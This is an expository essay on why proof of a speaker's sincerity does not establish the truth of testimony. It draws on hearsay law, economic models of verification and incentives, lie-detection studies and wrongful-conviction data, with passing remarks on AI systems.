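# Checking the claims of informants who are sincerely mistaken

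## Lies, honest mistakes and guesses

People learn much of what they know from others. Few have measured a coastline or watched blood circulate, and nobody remembers being born. Philosophers call what others tell us testimony, whether it comes from a witness under oath or a stranger giving directions. An informant is any person or system whose statement a listener takes as evidence that the statement is true. Informants are sometimes wrong, and listeners have two familiar safeguards. Verification means comparing a claim with evidence that does not depend on the speaker's word. Incentive exposure means showing the listener what the speaker gains or loses if she believes him. The prospect of a check can also change what a speaker chooses to say, which is called deterrence. These measures give a liar reason to worry, but their effect on a speaker who is wrong in good faith is less obvious.

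Suppose that on a rainy Sunday a woman with a headache asks her housemate about the pharmacy on the corner, and he tells her, "It doesn't open on Sundays." In fact it does. He may be lying because he doesn't want to go out in the rain, though he walked past the open door a week ago. Or he may be sincerely mistaken because he remembers seeing the shutters down, but that was on a public holiday that fell on a Monday. In both cases the woman hears the same words and stays at home with her headache. She could phone the pharmacy, but most conversations give the hearer no chance to make such a check. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* (2006) points out that hearers can seldom seriously check a speaker's reliability or sincerity during the exchange.

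She needs to know whether he believes what he is telling her and, separately, whether his beliefs about the pharmacy's hours reliably match the facts. An informant who says what he believes is sincere, whether or not the belief is true. His competence is how reliably his beliefs on a matter match the facts, and it varies by subject. He may know the bus times well but often be wrong about shops. A lie is a statement that the speaker believes is false and makes in order to get the listener to believe it. An honest mistake is a false statement that the speaker believes.

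The housemate may also be guessing, meaning that he states something as if he knew it but has no settled belief about it. He may never have noticed when the pharmacy opens, and may give a definite answer only to end the conversation. If he had said "probably not, but I've never looked", she would have known how little evidence he had.

### The four sources of false testimony

Lawyers have long worked on this problem because of hearsay, the use in court of a statement that someone made elsewhere, without cross-examination. *Triangulating Hearsay* (Tribe, 1974) represents the reasoning behind the hearsay rule as a triangle whose corners are the utterance, the speaker's belief and the fact. A juror who relies on the statement infers the belief from the utterance, then the fact from the belief. The first inference can fail because the statement is ambiguous or insincere, and the second because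 the speaker misperceived or misremembered the fact.

The housemate could mislead in all four ways. He might mean only that the prescription counter stays shut. He might be lying. He might have moved a Monday to a Sunday in his memory, or he might have misread the sign on the door. Only one of the four is a lie, so a listener who has satisfied herself that he is sincere still has three ways of going wrong. (Tribe listed kinds of failure and gave no frequencies. It does not follow that three false statements in four are honest.)

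Tribe's own example is an action rather than a spoken claim. In 1971, when the United States was preparing a nuclear test at Amchitka in Alaska, James Schlesinger, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told reporters that he was taking his wife and daughters to the site. Someone might offer the trip in court as evidence that the blast was reasonably safe. But Tribe observed that Schlesinger was apparently trying to calm public fears, so the trip may not have expressed a real belief that the test was safe. Even if he believed it was safe enough to bring his family, he could have been wrong, because he may have forgotten or misread some of the relevant data.

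The likelihood ratio measures how many times more probable a statement is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a housemate never lies, but his memory of whether a shop opens on Sundays is right four times in five. He says "it doesn't open" with probability 0.8 when that is true and 0.2 when it is false, so the ratio is 4. A second housemate, who has a perfect memory but says the opposite of what he believes one time in five, also has a ratio of 4. On those figures, a listener should give both men the same weight. But she would try to improve the ratio differently for each, since a reason to be candid could help with the second man but wouldn't improve the first man's memory. One could object that a listener needs to know only how often such statements accompany such facts, and not what goes on in the speaker's mind. Tribe answered this objection in a footnote, roughly by saying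 that even someone who reasons purely from frequencies will find that a speaker's use of language, tendency to lie and eyesight affect the frequency.

### What a listener may require

Philosophers disagree about how much of this a listener must settle before believing anyone. Hume argues in *Of Miracles* (1748) that trust in testimony rests only on our experience that reports usually match the facts. When told that a dead man has come back to life, he asks whether it is more probable that the speaker should "either deceive or be deceived" or that the event happened. Thomas Reid replied in 1764 that children trust before they have any such experience. He argued that credulity would grow with age if it came from reasoning, but that it is in fact "strongest in childhood, and limited and restrained by experience" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony*).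 On Reid's view, the listener needs no prior evidence in the speaker's favour, and experience teaches her when to hold back. Fricker, in *Against Gullibility* (1994), rejects any general right to trust speakers without assessing them. She requires the listener to watch every speaker for signs of untrustworthiness, and she counts a speaker as trustworthy about an utterance only if the utterance is sincere and the speaker is competent on that point.

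Hume had asked for much the same two qualities, competence and sincerity. His ideal witnesses to a miracle have enough good sense and learning to rule out delusion, and enough integrity to rule out an intent to deceive. He also wanted them to have an incentive to tell the truth and to face the prospect of verification, so they have a reputation to lose and testify to events so public that a falsehood would unavoidably be detected. Elsewhere he lists a witness's stake in a claim among the ordinary grounds for suspicion.

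Fricker counts a speaker as competent about a claim if the claim would be true were the speaker sincerely to assert it on this occasion. Listeners may presume sincerity as long as they stay alert for deceit and see none. They may presume competence only on subjects where people are nearly always right, such as their own name, what they had for breakfast or the familiar objects in front of them. On other subjects, the listener needs to know something specific about this speaker's abilities and circumstances. The difference between sincerity and competence matters because, in Fricker's view, most people lie badly and give themselves away, while an honest false belief leaves much less to notice. Michaelian's *In defence of gullibility* (2010) uses research on lie detection to argue that monitoring speakers does no better than trusting them blindly. In a later essay, *Unreliable Testimony*, Fricker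 restates her requirement as an effective filter that would block belief in any false testimony the listener might easily meet, whether from deceit or honest error.

### Hard cases

Suppose the lying housemate is out of date. He believes the pharmacy opens on Sundays and says it doesn't, but the owner changed the hours last week. His statement is true, yet he has still lied, because the speaker must believe a lie is false, but it need not be false. Fricker mentions this would-be liar as a fluke. If an informant has both of the faults described above, and each occurs independently one time in five, he will speak truly 68 times in 100, 64 times because he remembers correctly and is honest, and 4 times because he misremembers and lies. His likelihood ratio falls to about 2.1, and the four truths he tells by luck are no reason to trust him.

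In *On Bullshit*, the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a speaker who does not care whether what he says is true. A liar has to keep track of the facts to lead someone away from them, but Frankfurt's speaker ignores them and says whatever suits his purpose. Often he has no settled belief, and then he is guessing. But a nervous student who blurts out a date in an oral exam is also guessing, and may care a great deal about getting it right. A salesman who believes his own patter may not care whether it is true, yet he still counts as sincere. A guess stated as fact is at fault even when it turns out to be true, because it presents the speaker as someone who knows. Several philosophers cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy hold that only knowledge entitles a person to assert something.

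Self-deception is harder to classify. Hume describes a religious enthusiast who imagines he sees what is not there, and a believer who knows his story is false but tells it anyway, with the best intentions, to promote a holy cause. The believer is lying, whatever his motives, while the enthusiast makes an honest mistake that his zeal helped to cause. A motivated belief is a sincere belief that the holder's interests helped to produce. The housemate who dislikes rain may hold one if he recalls the lowered shutters more readily than the open door. He would then share the liar's interest in staying dry, so learning of that interest gives the woman some reason to doubt him but does not tell her whether he is lying. The definitions also do not cover every case, since someone who half knows the truth and avoids thinking about it may have no belief definite enough for either label.

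An honest person can pass on someone else's lie. *Testing Tribe's Triangle* (Sevier, 2015) recounts the 1603 treason trial of Sir Walter Raleigh, where the Crown's only live witness was a boat pilot named Dyer. He testified that a Portuguese man in Lisbon had told him that Raleigh and Lord Cobham would cut the king's throat before the coronation. The jury convicted Raleigh, though his part in the plot remains an open question. Dyer may have reported the conversation accurately. But if the man in Lisbon was lying, Dyer's belief in the plot was an honest mistake, and examining Dyer's motives would not have revealed the other man's. If ten sailors had brought home the same story from the same man, they would have shared a common source of error, which is one cause that makes several informants wrong in the same way.

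When a witness repeats someone else's words, each of Tribe's four infirmities can occur twice, once in the original speaker and once in the witness. Sevier tested whether jurors notice. His mock jurors, judging an invented criminal case, discounted faulty hearsay by the same amount whether the fault lay with the witness in court or with the absent speaker. In another study, mock jurors discounted hearsay more as the number of retellings grew. Participants in these studies judged hearsay better than the hearsay rule assumes, at least when the case materials contained the flaw.

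The last case gives a reason to doubt that an informant must be sincere. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey imagines Stella, a devoutly Christian schoolteacher who rejects evolution but thinks it her duty to teach what the evidence best supports. She tells her pupils that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. She does not believe this, but they learn something true from her. Philosophy Now's *Learning from Words*, a review of Lackey's book, explains that hearers are usually thought to learn from a speaker's beliefs, which the words convey, whereas Lackey holds that they learn from the statement. Zimmerman (2008), in another review titled *Learning from Words*, thinks she succeeds in showing that reliability as a speaker matters, not reliability as a believer.

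Taken strictly, the definition of a lie covers Stella if she means her pupils to believe the lesson, which is awkward because few people would call her a liar. Critics of the example answer that somebody further back in the chain, from whom Stella learned the theory, does know it to be true. That seems right, but the pupils would still learn nothing about human origins by probing Stella's convictions. Sincerity and competence together are enough to make a statement true, but Stella's statements follow the facts for a different reason, which is that she respects the evidence. An AI system's statements could also follow the facts without depending on its sincerity, whether or not it has beliefs.

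### Two ideas of honesty

Everyday speech blurs some of these distinctions, because people call a speaker honest for different reasons. In *When liars are considered honest* (2024), Lewandowsky, Garcia and colleagues separate fact-speaking, which aims to convey the actual state of the world, from belief-speaking, which aims to express sincerely what the speaker thinks. They set out to explain why 75 per cent of Republicans in an NBC poll of April 2018 considered Donald Trump honest, although fact-checkers counted more than 30,000 false or misleading claims during his first presidency. They suggest that his supporters were responding to sincerity. They write that his claim that vaccines cause autism is false, but that he may believe it. If he does, the claim is an honest mistake in the sense used here, and the word "liars" in the paper's title does not fit it.

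To see how common belief-speaking is, Lewandowsky and colleagues analysed four million tweets posted by members of the US Congress between 2011 and 2022. They scored each tweet for how close it was in meaning to words such as "feel" and "guess" (belief-speaking) and to words such as "evidence" and "evaluate" (fact-speaking). They then looked up the news sites the tweets linked to in NewsGuard, which rates sites for trustworthiness on a 100-point scale. In both parties, more fact-speaking went with better sources. Among Republicans, a 10 per cent rise in belief-speaking went with a drop of 12.8 points in source quality, but they found no such link among Democrats. They concede that these findings do not explain why Trump's supporters thought him honest. The scores also measure a style of wording, which a calculating politician can adopt as easily as a sincere one, and NewsGuard rates whole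 sites, not individual articles.

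## How verification and known incentives restrain a liar

A listener often cannot tell whether a speaker is calculating, but she can reduce what a calculating speaker can expect to gain by lying. A lie benefits the liar only if the listener believes it and he gets away with it. The threat of a check makes the lie harder to get away with, and exposing his incentives makes her less likely to believe him.

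### The threat of a check

Suppose a salesman can claim $100 for a client dinner that never took place. If the claim passes, he gains the $100. If the accounts office catches it, the office refuses to pay and fines him $400. If he claims nothing, he gains nothing. Call his gain G, his loss L, and the share of claims that the office checks v, and assume for now that a check always exposes a false claim. He gains G with probability 1 − v and loses L with probability v, so the lie is worth (1 − v)G − vL on average. Telling the truth pays at least as well as lying when v is at least G/(G + L).

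With G = 100 and L = 400, the threshold is checking one claim in five. At that rate, a false claim has an 80 per cent chance of earning the informant $100 and a 20 per cent chance of costing him $400, so on average he gains nothing by lying. At any higher rate, he does better to be honest. A fine of $900 would lower the threshold to one claim in ten, so a heavy penalty can replace some of the checking. With no fine, G/(G + L) equals 1, and he can expect to gain by lying unless the office checks every claim.

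Checks also miss some false claims. If a check exposes a false claim with probability d, the condition becomes vd ≥ G/(G + L), and auditors who overlook half of the false claims they examine must examine two in five claims. If no record could contradict the salesman, d is zero and no amount of checking will deter him. Deterrence also depends on the rate of checking he expects, so a secret audit may catch him but cannot have influenced what he claimed.

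Salesmen file honest claims because they expect an audit, but after a year of clean audits a manager may want to stop auditing. Suppose a check costs the office $5 and an undetected false claim costs it $100. Ignoring any fines it collects, an office that decided case by case would check only if it expected at least one claim in twenty to be false. In the simplest version of this game, false claims settle at about 5 per cent, because with fewer of them the office would stop checking and lying would become profitable again. The office can do better by committing in advance to check slightly more than one claim in five, whatever it has found recently.

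Economists treat the choice of what to check as a design problem. *Costly verification in collective decisions* (Erlanson and Kleiner, 2020) studies a decision-maker who must choose between a new policy and the old one, relying on informants with private information about the new policy's value to her. She cannot pay them for the truth, but she can verify any report at a cost. In the best scheme for her, an informant may simply vote for or against the new policy, and she counts the vote at a preset value. He may instead report an exact figure, which she discounts by the cost of checking it. She checks only the reports that change the decision.

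Suppose a division head tells his chief executive that a new plant is worth $10 million to the company. Consultants would charge $1 million to check this, so she counts his report as 9. She would have counted a plain vote in favour, with no figure attached, as, say, 2. If the other directors' reports add up to −5, the plant would be rejected on his plain vote but approved on his figure, so she calls in the consultants. If they add up to 3, the plant is approved either way and she saves the fee. When a check exposes a lie, she decides against the liar. Nobody gains by lying under this scheme, so nobody lies, and Erlanson and Kleiner point out that she can therefore threaten the severest penalty available without affecting her decisions. The penalty would affect them if the division head could be honestly wrong about his own plant, because she would sometimes punish a man who had not lied.

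### Showing the listener what the speaker gains

Suppose a seller earns a commission on product B and nothing on product A. If he cares only about the commission, he says "buy B" whichever product is better. A buyer who knows about the commission learns nothing from this, since the likelihood ratio is 1. But if the seller says "buy A", he gives up his commission, and the most likely explanation is that he thinks A is better.

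A seller who earns a commission on B and cares only about money would never say "buy A". Suppose that three in ten sellers always recommend the product they know to be better and the other seven always recommend B. Then "buy A" comes only from an honest seller, and only when A is better. All sellers say "buy B" when B is better, and 70 per cent say it when A is better, so a buyer is about 1.4 times as likely to hear it when B is better. If she started at even odds, hearing "buy B" would raise her estimate of the chance that B is better to 59 per cent. If she hadn't known about the commission, she might have treated the recommendation as conclusive.

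Disclosing a seller's incentives also weakens his motive for lying, because a pitch that buyers discount earns less. If disclosure cuts the average gain from a lie from $100 to $50 while the penalty stays at $400, the share of claims that must be checked to deter lying falls from one in five to one in nine. But the disclosure has to cover everything the seller stands to gain. If the makers of A pay him a secret bonus larger than his commission on B, "buy A" is the self-serving advice, and a buyer who knows only about the commission will trust it more than she should.

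American courts apply similar reasoning to statements against interest, which they admit as an exception to the hearsay rule when the speaker is unavailable to testify. The statement must be so damaging to the speaker's finances or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if he believed it to be true. Meeting this test is evidence that the speaker was sincere, but it doesn't show that he was competent to judge the facts.

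The seller's advice is worthless because his commission does not depend on which product is better. Most conflicts of interest are milder. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a speaker can still communicate through "cheap talk", meaning statements that are free to make, bind nobody and cannot be verified, when his interests partly match the listener's.

Suppose a roofer has inspected a roof and knows how much work it needs, on a scale from 0 to 100 on which every amount is equally likely. The owner wants exactly that much work done, and the roofer would like to do 10 points more. Each of them has a loss proportional to the square of the gap between the work done and the work they want. If the owner believed exact figures, the roofer would add 10 to each one, so she can't rely on them. But he can credibly tell her whether the job is small or large. Suppose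 she takes "small" to mean below 30 and "large" to mean above 30, and orders the midpoint of the range he reports, either 15 or 65. If the roof needs exactly 30, the roofer would like to do 40, which is 25 points from either order, so he doesn't mind which word he uses. He prefers to say "small" if the roof needs less than 30 and "large" if it needs more, so he has no reason to lie, but the owner learns only a rough range.

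The boundary between the two words lies at 50 − 2b, where b is the extra work the roofer wants. As b grows, "small" covers fewer roofs, and when b reaches 25 points it covers none, so nothing the roofer says can inform the owner. An owner who knows about the conflict of interest can therefore work out how coarse a statement she can safely believe, but she still needs a check or a penalty to get the roofer's exact figure.

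### When to trust a stranger

The political scientists Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins asked how voters who know little about an issue could safely take advice from strangers. *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998) sets out four conditions, each of which can be sufficient for trust if it is strong enough. The speaker may share the listener's interests, have to make a considerable effort to speak, face a threat of verification, or face penalties for lying. Effort is a reason for trust when a speaker with nothing true to report would not think speaking worth the trouble. Lupia and McCubbins call effort, verification and penalties external forces, and these can make even a speaker with conflicting interests trustworthy.

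The listener must also think that the speaker has the knowledge she needs. Lupia (2004), in *Models from The Democratic Dilemma*, sets out the underlying model, in which a listener chooses between two options after a speaker tells her which is better. She assigns a probability c to their having common interests and a probability k to his knowing the answer. Lupia proves that, without external forces, she will act on his word only if c is greater than one half and k is greater than zero. Even then, whether she follows him depends on what she believed beforehand and how much she would lose by choosing wrongly.

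The first requirement is needed because an informed speaker tells the truth if his interests agree with the listener's and lies if they conflict. If c is the probability that their interests agree, his statement has a likelihood ratio of c/(1 − c), which is 9 when c is 0.9 and falls to 1 when c is 0.5. Doubt about his knowledge weakens the statement further. If c is still 0.9 but there is an even chance that he is ignorant and picks an answer at random, the ratio drops to about 2.3. If he is certainly ignorant, the ratio is 1 because he can only be guessing.

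Lupia and McCubbins tested the model with coin tosses. A listener earned $1 for each toss she predicted correctly. She could not see the coin, but an adviser told her "heads" or "tails" before she predicted. Hidden rolls of a die determined whether the adviser earned money when she was right or when she was wrong, and whether he knew how the coin had landed. In some trials the experimenters added a penalty for lying, a cost of speaking, or a chance of verification, in which case they might replace his report with the true one. Advisers who shared the listener's interests sent truthful reports far more often than advisers with conflicting interests, and listeners trusted them more. When an adviser with conflicting interests faced a large enough penalty, he mostly told the truth, and listeners trusted him about as often as they trusted an adviser who shared their interests.

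Boudreau, McCubbins and Coulson, in *Knowing when to trust others*, reran the listener's half of the game with 47 adults, who earned 50 cents for each correct prediction. In one condition the person sending the reports supposedly earned 50 cents whenever the listener was right, and in another whenever she was wrong. The third condition was the same as the second, except that he also lost $1 for every false report, so lying could never profit him. Listeners followed the reports 92 per cent of the time under common interests, 58 per cent under conflicting interests and 93 per cent with the penalty. They also took longer to respond when interests conflicted. The sender did not exist, and the experimenters had programmed the reports to match the earlier results. The percentages therefore measure how far people trust a speaker whose incentives they know, not how honest such speakers are.

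In a second experiment, Boudreau and colleagues recorded listeners' brain activity and found stronger responses to reports from a person who shared the listener's interests than to reports from a person who faced a penalty. They suggest that listeners find reports from the person with shared interests slightly more informative, even though they act on both equally often. This interpretation is tentative, but listeners would have some reason to prefer those reports, since a penalty works only if somebody enforces it.

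Outside the laboratory, people have to judge interests and knowledge for themselves. Lupia and McCubbins also ran a telephone survey of 1,464 people, in which most respondents heard that one of two American talk show hosts, Rush Limbaugh or Phil Donahue, supported or opposed spending on prisons. Interviewers then asked respondents what their own opinion was, how much the host knew about the subject, and how often they agreed with him. Lupia concludes that a host's influence depended on how much respondents thought he knew and how much they thought they agreed with him, and that sharing his ideology mattered only by affecting these perceptions.

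### Competing experts

Courts often hear two informants who want opposite verdicts. Boudreau and McCubbins (2008), in *Nothing But the Truth?*, recreated this contest on a small scale with 324 students. Listeners had 60 seconds to answer a two-choice mathematics problem from the SAT, the American college admission test, gaining 50 cents for a right answer and losing 50 cents for a wrong one. Two other students, the experts, had seen the solution, and each announced "a" or "b" before the listeners answered. One expert gained 50 cents for every listener who answered correctly and lost 50 cents for every one who answered wrongly. The other had the opposite payoffs. Listeners knew that the experts were adversaries but not which expert had which payoffs.

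In some rounds the experimenters charged an expert $1, $5 or $15 for any false statement. In others they checked statements before passing them on, either always or with a 50 per cent chance, and replaced any false ones with the correct answer, sometimes also charging the expert they had caught. In further rounds the experts exchanged reasons. The table gives the estimated changes in percentage points. Changes for the experts are relative to competition alone, and changes for the listeners are relative to a control group who heard no experts.

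| Condition | Experts telling the truth | Listeners answering correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Competition alone | (baseline) | +14 (not significant) |
| $1 penalty for any lie | +41 | +51 |
| $5 penalty for any lie | +45 | +50 |
| $15 penalty for any lie | +44 | +56 |
| 50% chance of a check | +5 (not significant) | +23 |
| 50% chance of a check, $1 if caught | +41 | +46 |
| Certain check | +22 (not significant) | +54 |
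| Certain check, $1 if caught | +46 | +58 |
| Exchange of reasons, free | −11 (not significant) | +44 |
| Exchange of reasons, $1 a turn | −5 (not significant) | +43 |

The rows for checks without a penalty fit the threshold well. When L is zero, an expert has nothing to lose by lying, and a 50 per cent chance of a check barely changed what experts said. Even when a check was certain, experts were not significantly more truthful. The certain check still helped listeners a great deal, because the experimenters corrected false statements before listeners received them. Almost all of the benefit here came from these corrections rather than from discouraging lies.

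The small penalties worked better than the threshold would suggest. The hostile expert was $1 better off for each listener he moved from the right answer to the wrong one, since he gained 50 cents instead of losing 50. With a $1 penalty, a lie that misled two of the eleven or so listeners would still have left him ahead. Yet truth-telling rose about as much with a $1 penalty as with a $15 one. Boudreau and McCubbins point out that an expert has little to gain by lying about an easy problem, which most listeners will solve unaided, but they had made no firm prediction for the small penalties. People may mind a penalty for lying more than the sum alone would explain, though the experiment was not designed to show this.

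When the experts exchanged reasons, the friendly one always told the truth and the hostile one always lied, even if he had to pay $1 for each turn, so the cost of speaking did not separate honest experts from dishonest ones. Listeners still improved, presumably because a good reason let some of them check the answer for themselves. Competition alone also helped when both experts gave the same true answer, raising the chance of a correct choice by 37 points, and both experts lied together only twice.

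Listeners with weaker mathematics gained the most. In a second analysis of the experiments, Boudreau and McCubbins (2009), in *Competition in the Courtroom*, divided listeners by their SAT mathematics scores. Under competition alone, the less skilled listeners made consistently worse decisions than the more skilled. Penalties, checks and reasons closed this gap, but did less to close the gap between hard problems and easy ones. The experimenters gave each expert the correct answer. This is the most important feature of the design for judging honest mistakes, because a real expert witness has to work out his own answer and may get it wrong.

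### Silence and its excuses

A speaker who is afraid to lie can still withhold information. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that a sceptical listener can often force the speaker to disclose everything, provided that the speaker can prove what he says and the listener knows he has the information.

Suppose every used car in a town has an inspection report with a score from 1 to 5, all five scores are equally common, and a car is worth $1,000 for each point. Owners may show the report or withhold it, but they cannot forge it. If buyers treated a car without a report as average, they would offer $3,000, and owners with a 4 or a 5 would show their reports to get more. Buyers would then realise that the cars without reports scored 1, 2 or 3, and would offer $2,000. Owners with a 3 would now show theirs, the offer would fall to $1,500, and owners with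 a 2 would follow. In the end, only owners with a 1 have nothing to gain by showing their reports. Buyers don't need penalties or audits, because they can assume that any car without a report scored 1.

This depends on the buyer's knowing that a report exists. In 1985 Ronald Dye analysed what happens when the speaker may have no information to disclose. Suppose that only half of the owners have had their cars inspected, and that an owner without a report cannot prove he has none. The silent owners now include those with no report, whose cars are worth $3,000 on average, and those hiding a 1 or a 2. The average value of a silent owner's car is about $2,570, so buyers offer that much. An owner with a 3 still does better to show his report, but owners with a 1 or a 2 do better to hide theirs, so the process stops there.

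The owner with a 1 gets about $1,570 more than his car is worth, at the expense of the honestly ignorant owners, who get on average about $430 less than theirs are worth. Silence hides a bad report better when more owners lack one. If only one owner in ten lacked a report, the only owners with reports who stayed silent would be those with a 1, and buyers would offer any silent owner about $1,710. A buyer could tell the two kinds of silent owner apart by finding out which cars had been inspected, but an owner's claim that he never had his car inspected is itself hard to check. A stricter penalty for false statements would not help, since an owner who stays silent has stated nothing.

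Milgrom and John Roberts argued in 1986 that even an unsophisticated judge can reach a fully informed decision if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, because each side has a reason to reveal what the other would like to hide. But a party can reveal only what it knows. If neither party to a lawsuit knows that a machine is faulty, their rivalry will not reveal the fault.

### What a liar has to know

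These measures all work by making lying or concealment less attractive than telling the truth, so they assume the speaker knows the truth and is choosing whether to tell it. The salesman knows there was no dinner, and the roofer has seen the roof. Dye's model and Lupia and McCubbins's model both allow for ignorant speakers, but those speakers have no information at all. Neither model includes a speaker with a false belief.

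The speaker must also respond to payoffs, which people do imperfectly. In the laboratory, Lupia and McCubbins paid some subjects to predict heads however the coin landed, yet those subjects predicted heads only 86 per cent of the time. When Boudreau and McCubbins talked to their own subjects afterwards, they learned that some who had behaved oddly were bored, had made a mistake or wanted to see what would happen. Such lapses weaken deterrence, but a penalty that influences most speakers still makes the average statement more reliable.

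Finally, the speaker must expect a check that can find the falsehood. An owner who knows his car scored 2 will hesitate to claim a 4 if the buyer might call the garage. But if he sincerely remembers a 4, he expects the garage to confirm it. As long as he is sure of his memory, even a heavy fine for lying gives him no reason to say anything else.

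## Why proof of sincerity is not proof of truth

A woman testifies that she saw the defendant take a bag from a station platform. She has never met him, nobody is paying her, and she gains nothing if the jury convicts. One juror decides that because she has no reason to lie, it must have happened. His conclusion combines two inferences, that she believes what she says because she has no motive to lie, and that what she says is true because she believes it.

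If a witness has no known motive to lie, a juror can usually infer that she believes her story, although she may have a motive that nobody has discovered. To infer that the story is true, he must also assume that she is competent on this point, meaning that her beliefs about who took the bag depend on who actually took it. He cannot learn from her motives whether she saw the thief for ten seconds in good light or for two seconds across the tracks. If she also passed a lie detector test, he would have better evidence that she believes her story, but he would know no more about how she came to believe it. Lupia and McCubbins likewise required listeners to think an adviser knowledgeable before relying on him, however closely their interests matched.

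### How much sincerity can add

Let s be the probability that a speaker is sincere. A sincere speaker makes the claim only when she believes it. She believes it with probability h if it is true and f if it is false, so h and f together describe her competence. An insincere speaker makes the claim whether or not it is true, like the seller who always says "buy B" or a person who guesses to please.

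If the claim is true, the listener hears it either from a sincere speaker who believes it or from an insincere one, with a total probability of s·h + 1 − s. If the claim is false, the total is s·f + 1 − s. The likelihood ratio of her statement is therefore

(s·h + 1 − s) / (s·f + 1 − s).

When s is 0, the ratio is 1 and the statement provides no evidence. When s is 1, the ratio is h/f. If h is greater than f, the ratio rises with s, so even perfect proof of sincerity cannot raise it above h/f. The table shows the probability that a listener who started at even odds should give the claim after hearing it.

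| h | f | Speaker has an even chance of being sincere | Speaker is certainly sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 66% | 99% |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 59% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 37% | 10% |

The top row might describe someone reading the time from a clock in front of her. She is almost never wrong, so the only serious doubt is whether she is honest. Proof of her honesty raises the listener's confidence in her claim from 66 per cent to 99. The speaker in the next row believes nine in ten true claims but also three in ten false ones, as might someone trying to recognise a stranger. Proof of her honesty raises the listener's confidence only from 59 per cent to 75.

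In the third row, h and f are equal. A gambler who feels sure of his horse nine times in ten, whether or not it goes on to win, may be sincere, but his confidence is no evidence about the race. In the bottom row, f exceeds h, so a sincere statement counts against the claim. This row could describe a party guest who has confused the names of two twins. When he says "that's Anna", it is usually Beth, so a listener who knows only that he is honest would usually greet the wrong twin. A listener who knows about his confusion but thinks he might be joking should put the chance that it is Anna at 37 per cent, and lower it to 10 once she learns that he means it.

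These percentages all depend on starting at even odds. If a claim initially had only one chance in a hundred of being true, testimony from a speaker known to be sincere, with h = 0.9 and f = 0.3, would raise that to about three in a hundred. Hume's objection to reports of a dead man coming back to life holds even if everyone agrees that the witness is honest.

Competence alone can also raise the likelihood ratio only so far. If a speaker always believes the truth and never a falsehood, the ratio is 1/(1 − s), which is only 2 if there is an even chance that she is insincere. A listener should therefore check whichever quality is in more doubt, and with a disinterested witness that is rarely sincerity. Suppose s is already 0.95, h is 0.9 and f is 0.3. A listener who started at even odds would now be 73 per cent confident in the claim. Certainty that the witness was sincere would add two percentage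 points. Learning instead that the witness had a good view, and that f was therefore 0.1, would raise the listener's confidence to 86 per cent.

### Detecting lies from demeanour

Most listeners have no proof that a speaker is sincere and look for it in the speaker's face and manner. In a survey of 4,840 people in 75 countries, about 64 per cent said that liars avert their gaze, and fewer than 1 per cent mentioned that a liar has a motive. Graham's *Deception detection research* reviews this survey and several decades of experiments on whether such signs identify liars. In a typical experiment, people watch recordings of speakers, half of whom are lying, and say which ones are honest. The psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled 206 of these studies, with more than 24,000 people judging the speakers, and found that they were right about 54 per cent of the time, compared with the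 50 per cent expected from guessing. Police officers and trial judges did no better than students.

Lying is hard to detect, mainly because liars show few signs of it. Eye contact is unrelated to lying. Liars may speak at a slightly higher pitch and have slightly wider pupils, but these differences are too small to help judge one person on one occasion.

Fricker, who thinks listeners can catch most liars by their manner, objected that laboratory liars usually lie on instruction and have nothing to fear. The communication researcher Timothy Levine had already run an experiment that largely meets this objection. He had students play a quiz for cash with a partner who was secretly working for him. When the experimenter left the room on a pretext, the partner suggested looking up the answers. Of 126 students, 30 cheated, and 18 of those denied it when an interviewer asked. These 18 had chosen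 to lie about something they had reason to hide. Other students then watched recordings of the interviews and correctly judged 56 per cent of the honest denials and 53 per cent of the dishonest ones. Levine also found that some people look honest and others look shifty whether or not they are telling the truth.

The formula shows how little a juror learns from a speaker's demeanour. Suppose half of all speakers are sincere and a juror judges liars and truth-tellers correctly 54 per cent of the time. If he judges a speaker honest, the probability that she is sincere rises from 50 to 54 per cent. With h at 0.9 and f at 0.3, his estimate of the probability that her claim is true rises from about 59 to about 60 per cent.

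A polygraph records breathing, blood pressure and sweating while a person answers questions, and an examiner interprets the readings as signs of truthfulness or deceit. Suppose it never made an error. Then s would be 1, the likelihood ratio would be h/f, and the juror's confidence would reach 75 per cent. The woman from the station platform would correctly pass if she sincerely believed she recognised the defendant, even if the thief was somebody else. The same limit would apply to a flawless lie detector for an AI system.

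American courts leave the job of detecting lies mainly to jurors. In a 1998 decision that refused to make polygraph evidence automatically admissible, four Supreme Court justices endorsed the maxim that "the jury is the lie detector". Griffin, in *False Accuracy in Criminal Trials*, cites this as one sign of how much American courts see questioning witnesses as a way to catch liars.

People do discover lies, but seldom by watching the liar. Researchers asked 202 American students how they had discovered a lie that someone had told them. About a third had learned of it from a third party, 18 per cent from physical evidence and 14 per cent from a confession, while 2 per cent had relied on the liar's behaviour. Graham notes that the researchers cautioned against relying on the exact percentages, because neither the students nor the lies they recalled were a random sample. A friend who saw a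 supposedly sick woman at the county fair has evidence about where she was, which would count against her story even if she believed it, whereas a confession or a guilty look can expose only a lie.

### Honest witnesses and wrongful convictions

Criminal trials provide the best-documented cases of sincere people who are wrong. Since the late 1980s, DNA tests have proved some convicted prisoners innocent, and lawyers have studied what misled the juries. Epstein (2007), in *The Great Engine That Couldn't*, reports that 61 of the first 70 such cases involved a mistaken identification. In an Associated Press study of the first 110, the share was nearly two-thirds.

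These counts are almost twenty years old, but they agree with evidence from before DNA testing. In 1932 the law professor Edwin Borchard published a study of 65 wrongful convictions, 44 of which rested mainly on mistaken identification. In eight of Borchard's cases the innocent man looked nothing like the real criminal, and in one case seventeen witnesses picked the same wrong man.

The figures give the share of known wrongful convictions that involved a bad identification. A juror would find it more useful to know the share of identifications that are wrong, which the figures do not give. Epstein mentions an estimate that mistaken identification accounts for about 0.5 per cent of American convictions, or some 4,500 a year, but concedes that nobody can prove it.

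In the 1950s the American judge Jerome Frank, who studied wrongful convictions, described much honest testimony as "subjectively accurate but objectively false". He argued that people fill gaps in memory with inferences and then honestly recall those inferences as things they saw.

### What cross-examination was built for

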